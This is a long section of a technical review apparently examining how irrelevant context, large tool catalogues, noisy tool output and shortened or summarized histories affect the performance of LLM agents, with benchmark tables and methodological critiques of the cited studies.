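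In *Just-In-Time Scene Graph Growth*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer but small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with real objects from the same scene. In their main example, the command was "pack my eyeglasses for travel". Given only the glasses, their case and a backpack, the model planned to put the glasses in the case and the case in the backpack. When the list also contained fifteen other objects, including a drill and two rocks, its plan ended once the glasses were in the case.

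They then repeated the comparison on 25 tasks, each time including the necessary objects plus 0, 5, 10 or 15 others. They counted how many of the necessary objects each plan mentioned, but did not carry out the plans.

| Added objects | All necessary objects mentioned (%) | Necessary objects not named in the command (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3 | 68.1 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 78.2 | 61.0 |
| 15 | 75.2 | 56.3 |

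The model almost always mentioned objects that the command named, with or without the surplus objects. Nearly all the drop in coverage was for objects it had to infer, such as the backpack. The 95 percent confidence interval for that drop is 2 to 23 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Between the shortest and longest lists, coverage of these inferred objects fell in nine tasks, rose in two and stayed the same in fourteen.

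The shortest list also hints at the answer, because everything on it is necessary. A reader who sees only glasses, a case and a backpack can guess that the backpack matters, just as people assume that the details in a word problem are relevant. Adding a drill and two rocks removes this hint, so some of the loss may come from its absence rather than from distraction. The comparison between five and fifteen added objects largely avoids this problem, and it showed a loss of about six points instead of twelve.

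Clutter was also not the model's main difficulty. In the apartment scenes, it mentioned only 37 percent of the unnamed objects when the list contained nothing else and 28 percent when it contained fifteen other objects, so perfect filtering would have left most of the omissions in place.

For robot controllers that do not plan with a language model, the form of the scene description can matter more than the number of objects. In *SIR* (2026), adding three to nine objects lowered the performance of controllers trained on images by 3.3 percent on average but hardly affected those trained on scene graphs.

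### Large tool catalogues

The five-service setup that Anthropic described has 58 tools, which is few compared with some catalogues. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which performance declined as the number of tools grew from one to 11,100. It also cites studies in which models called tools less accurately when researchers enlarged the catalogue or added tools with similar meanings. *ComplexMCP* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 with catalogues ranging from no surplus tools to the full set. Success rates fell for several of the four as the catalogue grew, so the problem was not confined to models from 2024.

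A long list can also lead a model to use tools less often. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests agents that can operate a computer either by clicking and typing or by calling tools. Normally, the agent sees only tools suited to the application it has open. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, it called tools less often and less accurately, which they attribute to the length of the descriptions. The tool it needed was still on the list, but the model could click instead of finding it.

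The order of the tool descriptions, which is irrelevant by the earlier definition, also had a substantial effect in that test. A comparison between a short and a long list can therefore mix the effect of adding tools with the effect of moving the useful ones.

Keeping tools away from the part of the system that plans also has drawbacks. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* compared a single GPT-4o context with a system that split planning and tool use between separate roles, with 6 to 25 distractors present. As the load grew, the split system slowed down by a factor of 1.38 and the single context by a factor of 3.24. But the single context scored higher on choosing the right inputs for tools (8.08 versus 7.12) and slightly higher on recognizing which steps depend on others.

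Another approach is to hide the catalogue and let the agent search it. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the agent describes the tool it wants, and a search program returns the closest matches, which the agent can then call. This keeps the list short at every step, but the agent can't see which other tools exist, and it has no reason to search for a suitable tool unless it suspects there is one.

Such a search can also seem more effective than it is. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) points out that finding something relevant is easy when the catalogue is small and the program returns many results. If four of 58 tools are useful, 20 tools chosen at random will include at least one of them 83 percent of the time. At least 16 of the 20 will be surplus, and a task that requires all four useful tools will usually fail.

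## Irrelevant documents, conversations and tool results

Most of an agent's context arrives after it starts work, as documents it retrieves, messages from users and output from the tools it calls. Much of this may be irrelevant to the next action. Tests with such material are more realistic than tests that add a sentence to an arithmetic problem, but several of them combine irrelevant information with false or missing information, so their overall scores don't isolate the effect of each.

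### Documents, chats and look-alikes

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark built from eleven existing sets of problems. Three sets contain questions about retrieved documents, three test mathematics, logic and science, three test for undesirable tendencies such as social bias, and two have the model act as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. Each problem appears alone and after each of three kinds of added text: 100 random documents, 20 random conversations between people and chatbots, and text that resembles the problem but doesn't help solve it. The added text usually runs to more than 12,000 tokens.

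The table shows the percentage of shop tasks that six models from 2025 completed.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random chats | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53.9 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |
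| Qwen3-4B | 48.7 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 20.0 |

In the shop tasks, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only four points, while random chats lowered it by 35 and look-alike text by 50. The chats may do more harm than the documents because the shop's agent also answers people's messages, so twenty earlier requests could distract it from the customer's. The airline tasks don't show this pattern, since documents and chats both lowered Gemini's score from 52.0 to 40.0 percent, and look-alike text lowered it only to 44.0.

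Adding look-alike text lowered the six models' scores on the shop tasks from between 49 and 75 percent to between 20 and 26 percent. Distraction alone would probably have left Gemini 2.5 Pro with more of its lead over a model with 4 billion parameters. The added text may have made many tasks nearly impossible, for instance by contradicting the shop's rules, in which case the drop shows the effect of an incorrect description rather than of irrelevant text.

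Lee and colleagues did use a language model to check that the look-alike text in NoisyBench left the right answers unchanged, but this removed only 2.7 percent of the problems, whereas GPT-5.5 rejected 88 percent of the supposedly irrelevant clauses in the NoOp audit. They also told the model that the text was an "incorrect option" and asked whether it was the same type of thing as the right answer. Those instructions make sense for a multiple-choice test but not for a long document.

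The scoring exaggerates the difference between the shop tasks and the rest. For customer service, a model gets credit only if it succeeds in all of k attempts, while for most other problems one success in k attempts is enough. If k were four, the attempts were independent and every task were equally hard, a fall in the score from 74.8 to 25.2 percent would mean that the chance of succeeding at a single attempt fell from 93 to 71 percent.

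For questions about retrieved documents, the look-alike passages came with the original datasets, and their effect varied widely between models. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 percent with these passages, while gpt-oss-120b's fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 percent. Larger Qwen3 models were generally less affected by added text, although the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well.

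The content of the added text also mattered, apart from its length. When Lee and colleagues kept the total length constant, a mixture of documents, chats and look-alike text did more harm than any one of them alone.

### Tools that help only with clean input

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools raised scores when the problems appeared on their own, but with each of the three kinds of added text, the models did worse with tools than without them. A developer who compared the two set-ups only on problems without added text would therefore choose the one that does worse when such text is present.

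Lee and colleagues suggest several reasons. An agent tends to treat whatever its tools return as reliable, and an early idea based on a distractor stays in its context and influences later steps. Irrelevant text can also lead the agent to run unnecessary searches, which add more irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not separate them. One way to separate them would be to clean up the search results but leave the other added text in place.

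### The 80 percent headline

The drop of up to 80 percent that Lee and colleagues report occurred in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. They attribute it in their abstract to "state-of-the-art models" and name Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example in their introduction, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest average drop was 38.3 percent.

The method of averaging also inflates the figure. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a score near zero can dominate the result. With look-alike text, the small model's score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8 percent. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to only 0.49:

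```
harmonic mean = 11 / (1.25 + 0.49) = 6.3
```

Without added text, the model's harmonic mean was 32.4, which gives the reported drop of 80.6 percent. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean reduces the drop from 38 to 29 percent.

Lee and colleagues also use the wrong result to support their claim that random text alone can make models misaligned. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 percent on questions about social bias, but that drop occurred with look-alike text. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0 percent, and random chats only to 84.0 percent.

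### Redundant output and broken tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and faults that arise while the agent works. It tested 24 models on customer service conversations (τ²-bench), deliveries and in-store services (VitaBench), and questions that require a search. The researchers used a language model to add noise to the user's messages or to the tool results. They repeatedly tuned its instructions to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so the noise is closer to a worst case than to the output of an ordinary tool.

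On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with noisy user messages and to 0.61 with noisy tool results. But "tool noise" combines five different faults. In one example, an agent looks up a flight reservation that includes one suitcase:

- *Redundant* output adds timestamps, a log number and a debugging message.
- *Misleading* output adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags without a fee.
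- *Erroneous* output gives the number of suitcases as three.
- *Incomplete* output leaves out some of the details.
- A *failure* returns only an error message.

Of these kinds of tool noise, only redundant output is meant to be irrelevant information as the term is used here, but the example of it also omits a detail from the original output, the number of bags the passenger has to pay for. The table shows success rates in percent for each kind of tool noise. The first three columns cover τ²-bench's retail tasks, and the last covers VitaBench's delivery tasks.

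| Tool output | GPT-5.2, retail | o3, retail | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, retail | GPT-5.2, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.2 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 62.1 |
| Redundant | 66.7 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| Misleading | 54.5 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Erroneous | 49.9 | 56.0 | 55.5 | 48.6 |
| Incomplete | 40.8 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 56.3 |
| Failure | 34.8 | 48.0 | 39.3 | 28.7 |

Redundant output lowered GPT-5.2's score on the retail tasks by six to seven points, while failures lowered it by 38. Across all 16 models whose results are broken down by type of noise, redundancy lowered the score by 5 to 8 points on retail tasks and by 1 to 2.4 points on deliveries. Most of the loss from tool noise comes from false, misleading or missing information, so GPT-5.2's fall from 0.81 to 0.61 does not measure the effect of irrelevant text.

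Erroneous tool output, like any false description, can lower performance, but this does not necessarily show a weakness in the models. An agent can't know that a report of three suitcases is wrong if nothing in its context contradicts it.

Some scores in the published breakdown are probably copies. For the in-store tasks, every model has exactly the same score with redundant output as with clean output. For the airline tasks, 15 of the 16 models have the same score with redundant tool output as with redundant user messages. This casts doubt on the largest reported effect of redundancy, a drop from 89.6 to 52.1 percent for Qwen3-Max with reasoning. GPT-5.2's clean score on deliveries also differs between tables, at 62.1 in one and 51.0 in another. The ranking of the faults is more credible than the exact figures, since redundancy is far less harmful than failures in both the retail and delivery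 results.

For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents act more cautiously at first, when they have little information about the situation, and have fewer choices left near the end.

### Unrelated tasks in the history

An agent that stays in one session also accumulates a record of finished work. In an early test, *Probing the Capacity of Language Model Agents to Operationalize Disparate Experiential Context* (George, Sypherd and Cashman, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than 1,615 tokens of an agent's history. To choose the better of two actions, the model had to combine two facts from different parts of the history, despite a trivial but distracting fact that came after them. All three models did worse than random choice.

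Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested agents on live websites. They split each of 56 tasks into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long. They also moved the agent to the last page of the last inserted task, as if the agent had just finished it.

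With 150,000 tokens of history, o4-mini's success rate fell from 46.2 to 21.2 percent and GPT-4.1's from 44.4 to 2.7 percent. Many agents repeated the same ineffective action until they reached the step limit, which happened in more than 40 percent of runs for both models. Others continued the most recent unrelated task. For example, one agent kept looking for restaurants on Yelp when it should have looked for a map of a theme park.

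These results reflect more than distraction, because the second part of the task deliberately omits a fact that the agent must recall from the first part, and the agent starts on the wrong website. On average across the different lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72 percent of runs, o4-mini in 41 percent and Claude 3.7 in 48 percent. When Claude 3.7 returned, it completed the task about 48 percent of the time, within the 40 to 50 percent range that Chung and colleagues give for runs without unrelated tasks. This suggests that its main difficulty was recovering the original task rather than carrying it out, although the tasks in which it returned may have been easier.

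Later models have much less trouble when each task is self-contained. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' results on up to 40 tasks in one session with their results on the same tasks in fresh sessions. Some tasks involved a simulated phone with email, a calendar and contacts, and others were software repairs. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their fresh-session results, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower.

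The earlier tasks were partly relevant, because all the tasks in a session concerned the same user or the same codebase. On the software tasks, the models inspected 24 to 32 percent fewer files than in fresh sessions, partly because they had already learned how the code was organized. This benefit could hide some harm from the longer history. GPT-5.4's average score on the software tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

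By default, the program running the agents summarized older parts of the history. When Froger and colleagues instead let the models keep up to 900,000 tokens of the original history, all three did worse on the software tasks than in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower.

Agents can also carry a false assumption from earlier work into later tasks. One agent wrote a script that fetched the user's contacts but stopped after 130, then reused it in later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with such fixed limits had a success rate of 77.2 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which kind of script to write, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

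### Whether longer reasoning filters out noise

Reasoning before acting could help a model ignore irrelevant material, but it could also lead the model to find a use for material it would otherwise have ignored.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) gives the clearest examples of the second outcome. One of its problems states that you have an apple and an orange, adds up to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when the distractors were about probabilities, and to about 80 percent when they were code.

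The researchers varied the length of reasoning by asking the model to use a certain amount, and by drawing five answers to each question and comparing the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method showed the largest decline, from 70 to 30 percent for DeepSeek R1 with five distractors, but this decline did not appear with the first method. The longest of five answers may be long because the model was already confused, in which case length would be a symptom of the problem. Claude Opus 4's decline is stronger evidence because it appeared with both methods.

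This did not happen with every model or task. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate on the problems with code when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC, the arithmetic test with one irrelevant sentence per problem. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect on the fruit problems with little or no reasoning, so more reasoning could hardly improve its score.

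Using the method of drawing five answers, Lee and colleagues found that longer answers were less accurate on all the benchmarks they examined when look-alike text was present. Without it, longer answers were more accurate on some benchmarks, including the shop tasks. This comparison has the same weakness as DeepSeek R1's result, since look-alike text may cause both the errors and the extra length. A study of image questions, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), also found that, in general, models trained to reason mention irrelevant visual details more often than the models they were built from, especially when their answers are wrong.

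Wang and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are mostly less robust to noise because they treat it as meaningful and build arguments around it. They based this conclusion on a comparison of groups that contain different models. They also tested seven of the models both with and without reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the success rates of these seven models on τ²-bench.

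| Model | Clean, without reasoning | Clean, with reasoning | Tool noise, without reasoning | Tool noise, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
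| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When tool output contained noise, five of the seven models scored higher with reasoning than without it, and the other two scored the same. Reasoning also reduced the share of original successes that those five lost. It raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score by two points with clean output and by nine with noisy output. Reasoning helped less on the noisy search questions, where it changed five of the seven scores by no more than two points.

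This doesn't mean that reasoning filters out irrelevant text, because tool noise also includes failures and false output. Of these seven models, only Qwen3-Max has scores for each type of noise, with and without reasoning, on the retail and delivery tasks. On retail tasks, reasoning raised its score by 4.5 points with clean output, 5.2 with redundant output and 12.5 with failures. On delivery tasks, the gains were 11.2, 11.1 and 5.8 points. Reasoning helped about as much with redundant output as with clean output on both, so it made the model better at the tasks but not noticeably better at ignoring surplus text.

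The web agent results also don't show clearly whether reasoning helps. Chung and colleagues attribute o4-mini's advantage over GPT-4.1 to reasoning, but the two models differ in other ways too. Claude 3.7, which they ran without extended reasoning, completed slightly more tasks than o4-mini on average across history lengths (25.1 percent compared with 21.7 percent).

Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* reports the largest cut in reasoning length, 74 percent, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview answering difficult science questions in a chat that already contained an unrelated problem and its solution. The model's accuracy fell by less than one point, while Kimi K2 Thinking lost eight points in the same condition. On the olympiad problems, the published losses of 9 to 15 percent match the condition in which models had to solve two problems at once. When the added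 text was Shakespeare's plays, the losses were between 2.5 and 9.8 points.

To test whether the plays caused models to stop early, the researchers took nearly complete reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It finished within 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46 percent when 16,000 tokens of the plays came first. The earlier reasoning was identical in both conditions, so the added text must have made the model more likely to stop.

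In Lee and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models reasoned for longer when the added text was more similar to the question. The two findings are compatible if models reason only briefly about obviously unrelated text but for longer about text that might matter. A long list of furniture might then make the parcel robot's planner check its route less carefully, while reports about other doors might make it reason for longer about the wrong doors.

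Asking a model to recheck its reasoning recovers only part of the accuracy lost to unrelated text. *Reasoning Shift* added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning that models had produced with the plays in their context. This raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 67.0 to 68.3 percent when the plays stayed in context. When they were removed before the check, accuracy rose to 71.8 percent, close to the 72.7 percent the model scored when it had never seen them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the check raised accuracy from 67.8 to 68.5 percent with the plays and to 69.3 percent without them, still well below the 74.5 percent it scored when it had never seen them.

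## Full transcripts, summaries and shortened histories

Developers can keep an agent's full message history in its context, list only the results of its actions, have a model write a summary, or delete the oldest part. Shorter histories cost less and may limit context rot, but their effect on decisions varies between tests. Some agents do better with a shortened history, while others succeed less than half as often as they do with the full one. Much of this variation comes from what each method deletes and whether the agent can get it back.

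### Eighteen drivers and eight descriptions

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 copies of GPT-4o play a traffic game for 40 rounds. In each round, every agent travelled from the same start to the same destination and chose whether to go through junction L or junction R. On one segment of each route, an agent loses 10 points times the number of agents using it. On the other segment, an agent always loses 210. If nine agents take each route, everyone loses 10 × 9 + 210 = 300 points, and an agent who switched would lose 310. This even split is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

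A second version adds a free bridge from L to R. A driver who crosses it uses both of the segments whose cost rises with traffic and avoids both fixed charges. If one driver crosses while the other 17 keep their routes, that driver pays 90 + 100 = 190. But if all 18 cross, each pays 180 + 180 = 360. Nobody gains by leaving the bridge, since that would cost 180 + 210 = 390. In the only equilibrium, therefore, everyone crosses the bridge and pays 60 points more than before it opened. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver worse off.

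After each round, the agents learned either their payoff, which was 400 minus their cost, or their *regret*. Regret is the best payoff an agent could have had in that round, given what the others did, minus the payoff it received. Suppose there is no bridge, and 13 drivers take the R route while five take the L route. A driver on the R route has a cost of 340 and a payoff of 60. If it had taken the L route instead, it would have been the sixth driver there, with a cost of 270 and a payoff of 130, so its regret is 70.

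The researchers also varied whether the agents saw everyone's choices or only their own, and whether the history was a full transcript or a summary. The transcript included the agent's own earlier replies, including its reasoning. The summary was a list of results compiled by the game software. Both covered every earlier round, and every prompt repeated the rules. The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the bridge, averaged over all rounds.

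| Feedback | Choices shown | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Everyone's | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoff | Own only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret | Everyone's | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret | Own only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

When agents saw full transcripts, payoffs and everyone's choices, fewer of them took the bridge than the six expected from random choice. Almost all of them took it when they saw summaries, regrets and only their own choices. In the 2009 laboratory experiment that Goodyear and colleagues modelled theirs on, an average of 14.82 of 18 people took it.

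An ideal planner would have taken the bridge under all eight descriptions. Crossing it replaces a fixed charge of 210 points with a traffic charge of at most 180, so it saves at least 30 points whatever the other drivers do. An agent can work this out from the rules alone, so by the earlier definition the record of past rounds is irrelevant to an agent that wants to minimize its own charges, unless it expects its choice to influence the other drivers later.

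However, the improvement comes only partly from removing clutter. A list of regrets also nearly gives away the answer, because drivers on the bridge always have a regret of zero and all others have a regret of at least 30. An agent that sees everyone's choices could calculate its regret from the rules, so being given the figure only saves it a calculation. An agent that sees only its own choices also gains new information, because the cost of the route through L depends on the traffic before L, while the driver's regret depends on the traffic after R.

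In three of the four comparisons, six to eight more agents used the bridge with summaries than with full transcripts. In the fourth, with regrets and own choices only, 17.52 agents already used it with the full transcript, so a summary could add very few.

Playing closer to equilibrium also left these agents worse off. In the version with the bridge, summaries generally lowered payoffs because more agents took the bridge. The agents that stayed off it were probably not cooperating. In the one published example from the condition with full transcripts, payoffs and everyone's choices, the agent avoided the crowded segment before L and considered the route through R because nobody had used it in the previous round.

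The version without the bridge gives better evidence that summaries improve decisions, because an agent has to predict what the others will do, and an even split is both the equilibrium and the outcome that loses the group the fewest points. The quieter route had on average only about 15 percent of the drivers with full transcripts, compared with about 40 percent with summaries. Drivers lose an average of 340 points when they split 15 to 3, and 304 when they split 11 to 7. After reading some of the agents' reasoning, Goodyear and colleagues suggested that full transcripts led agents to consider only the previous round, which would explain why so many moved to the same route at once. The experiment used only GPT-4o, so newer models may be less sensitive to how the history is described.

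### Deleting the model's own replies

The summaries in the traffic game kept the result of every round but removed the agents' earlier reasoning. They also shortened the text and changed its layout, so the comparison can't show which of these changes helped.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the model's earlier replies. They began with conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece and a model answered after each piece. The conversations covered 627 tasks and five models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna. They then replayed the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. This removed no requirements, because the user's messages contained the whole task.

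Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.069 in a subset of 264 conversations. When the researchers repeated the replacement word to match the length of each original reply, the gain was 0.068. The harm therefore came from the content of the replies, not their length.

That harm often came from particular replies. The researchers took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7 percent of the conversations, although most replacements changed nothing. This share exaggerates how often the replies were to blame, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and some failures would have disappeared on any second attempt. For one of the models, Qwen3-14B, edited replays did better than unedited ones, so chance doesn't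 explain all of the improvement.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes an error caused by an old reply. A model had written code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and the user asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier answer in the context, the model copied a setting that suited UMAP into the new code and introduced a bug. The study also found that models could often answer just as well with much less of the conversation in context.

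### Deleting the record of the task

A model can safely work without its old replies if the user's messages still contain everything it needs. In many tasks, however, the history is the only record of the current state.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested this with three kinds of task: updating account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying edits to a short string. Nine models, most from 2024 and several of them small, received between 2 and 32 instructions in three ways. Mittal reports how quickly the log-odds of success fell as the number of steps grew. The table converts this rate into the factor by which the odds changed each time the number of steps doubled.

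| Condition | What the model received | Change in odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | × 0.64 |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent turns | × 0.50 |
| Padded | All the instructions in one prompt | × 0.67 |

At these rates, a model that completed 80 percent of two-step tasks would complete about 41 percent of 32-step tasks with the full history, but only 20 percent with the shortened one. The difference between these two rates of decline is too large to be due to chance. In the padded condition, success declined about as fast as with the full history but was lower at every number of steps.

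Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps and not by the length of the context, but the experiment can't establish this. Despite its name, the padded condition adds no irrelevant text, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of such text. The compressed condition removes evidence as well as length, so the model can no longer use the earlier instructions to correct a wrong balance in the carried-over state. The result is good evidence against cutting a record that later steps depend on, but it doesn't show that a long context is harmless.

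The paper also projects success rates for well-known benchmarks from a mean reliability of 0.61 per step. By its own formula, the chance of completing eight such steps would be 0.61⁸, or 2 percent. The published projections are far higher, so they don't follow from the stated reliability.

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how removing an agent's plan from the record changes the model's internal vectors. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. They had the agent write a plan before its second action, and later replayed the same actions and observations without the plan. Before each action, they compared the vectors in the two versions, using a measure that is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. The difference was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan, and 0.110 before the second.

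Despite this drop, the agent may still have needed its plan after one action. Both replays included the agent's reasoning from the original run, which repeated parts of the plan, and the two histories differed in length. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time.

In a separate experiment, the agent succeeded in 56.7 percent of 150 runs with its full history. With only the standing instructions and the last four messages, it succeeded in 22.0 percent. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7 percent, and occasional reminders of the plan gave 24.7 percent. Results for the three shortened histories differ by at most six runs, so there is no evidence that either way of preserving the plan helped.

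The shortened histories lacked most of the agent's actions and observations as well as the plan, so the large drop doesn't show that losing the plan was the cause. A plan to look for a mug and heat it doesn't include which cupboards the agent has already found empty. The summaries in the traffic game, by contrast, still listed the result of every round.

### Deleting failed searches

Agents that answer questions by searching the web can do better when much of their history is removed. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* that such agents often gave up, or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt, long before they ran out of context. The researchers tried seven ways of managing the history, including replacing it with a summary whenever it reached 32,000 tokens. The table shows the results for two models on BrowseComp, a set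 of questions that require long searches.

| | Qwen3.5, full history | Qwen3.5, summaries | GLM-4.7, full history | GLM-4.7, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 35.0 | 46.6 | 33.8 | 49.0 |
| Gave up, or wrong and unsure (%) | 53.4 | 2.4 | 58.2 | 1.4 |
| No answer (%) | 0.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Average tool calls | 21.7 | 57.7 | 27.7 | 62.8 |

With summaries, the agents almost never gave up, but many searched until they reached a limit without answering. When the researchers kept Qwen3.5's full history and asked it to continue, the share of runs that ended in giving up or doubt fell only from 53.4 to 53.0 percent. These endings were also more common when the history contained more steps without progress. The record of failed attempts itself therefore seems to make agents less likely to keep searching.

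Part of the gain comes from extra work, since agents with summaries made more than twice as many tool calls. To allow for this, Xia and colleagues ran agents with full histories several times, discarded attempts that ended in doubt and took the most common answer. With the same number of tool calls, this matched or beat the best shortened histories on one of three question sets. The best shortened histories still did better on the other two, where agents gave up more often.

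*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of shortening an agent's history and examines when the agent should shorten it. GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model than GLM-4.7, answered 36.6 percent of search questions correctly with its full history. Whenever the history filled 30 percent of the context window, the researchers deleted it, kept only the last three turns, or replaced it with a summary. Accuracy was 38.2 percent with deletion, 41.2 percent with the last three turns and 41.5 percent with summaries.

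Even complete deletion did no harm here. The agent still had the question and could find the same web pages again, whereas the models in Mittal's compressed condition could not return to an earlier instruction. Shortening the history also gave the agent room for more searches, so the gains over the full history can't be attributed to reduced distraction alone.

A summary at the wrong moment can still remove a result that the agent needs. In a test on olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-4B summarized its work at fixed intervals and often changed its answer afterwards. Of 2,495 changes between right and wrong answers, 1,009 (40.4 percent) were from right to wrong, and the other 1,486 were from wrong to right.

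Li, Zhang and colleagues gave models a checklist for deciding when to summarize. At regular intervals, the model had to judge whether it had finished a part of the problem and quote evidence from its own work. If it was in the middle of a derivation, it continued without summarizing. The checklist raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 41.4 to 45.5 percent with a similar number of tokens, and GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on search questions from 41.5 to 46.4 percent. Models that could summarize at any time but had no checklist did about as well as those that summarized at fixed intervals. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, and the strongest current models may need less guidance.

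### Deleting old files and forgotten rules

Software agents keep much of their state in files, so they can also recover what a summary omits by rereading those files. But each reread adds another copy to their history. An agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again has two versions in its context, and only the second is current. In *CORVUS*, Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that 26 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts to read a file were repeats on one set of tasks.

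Their system keeps a list of the files the agent has opened and inserts their current contents before each step, so the context contains at most one inserted copy of each file. On 573 software tasks, this cut the average input of four models by between 9 and 50 percent and changed the share of tasks they solved by between −1.2 and +1.4 percentage points. Removing duplicate and outdated copies therefore saved money with little effect on how many tasks the agents solved.

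Summarizing removes far more of the history. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on long tasks such as reproducing the results of a research paper. Whenever the history reached a set limit, the agent wrote a summary and continued from it. With a limit of 380,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models wrote at most two summaries per run on average. With a limit of 160,000, the GPT models wrote between 15 and 28, yet the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed.

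GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, was more sensitive to the limit, scoring about 0.60 on the research papers with the higher limits and 0.38 with the lowest. When the researchers removed GPT-5.4's earlier reasoning before it wrote each summary, its score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the other two models were unaffected. Each of these scores is based on at most six runs, two for each of three papers, and excludes runs without a valid submission.

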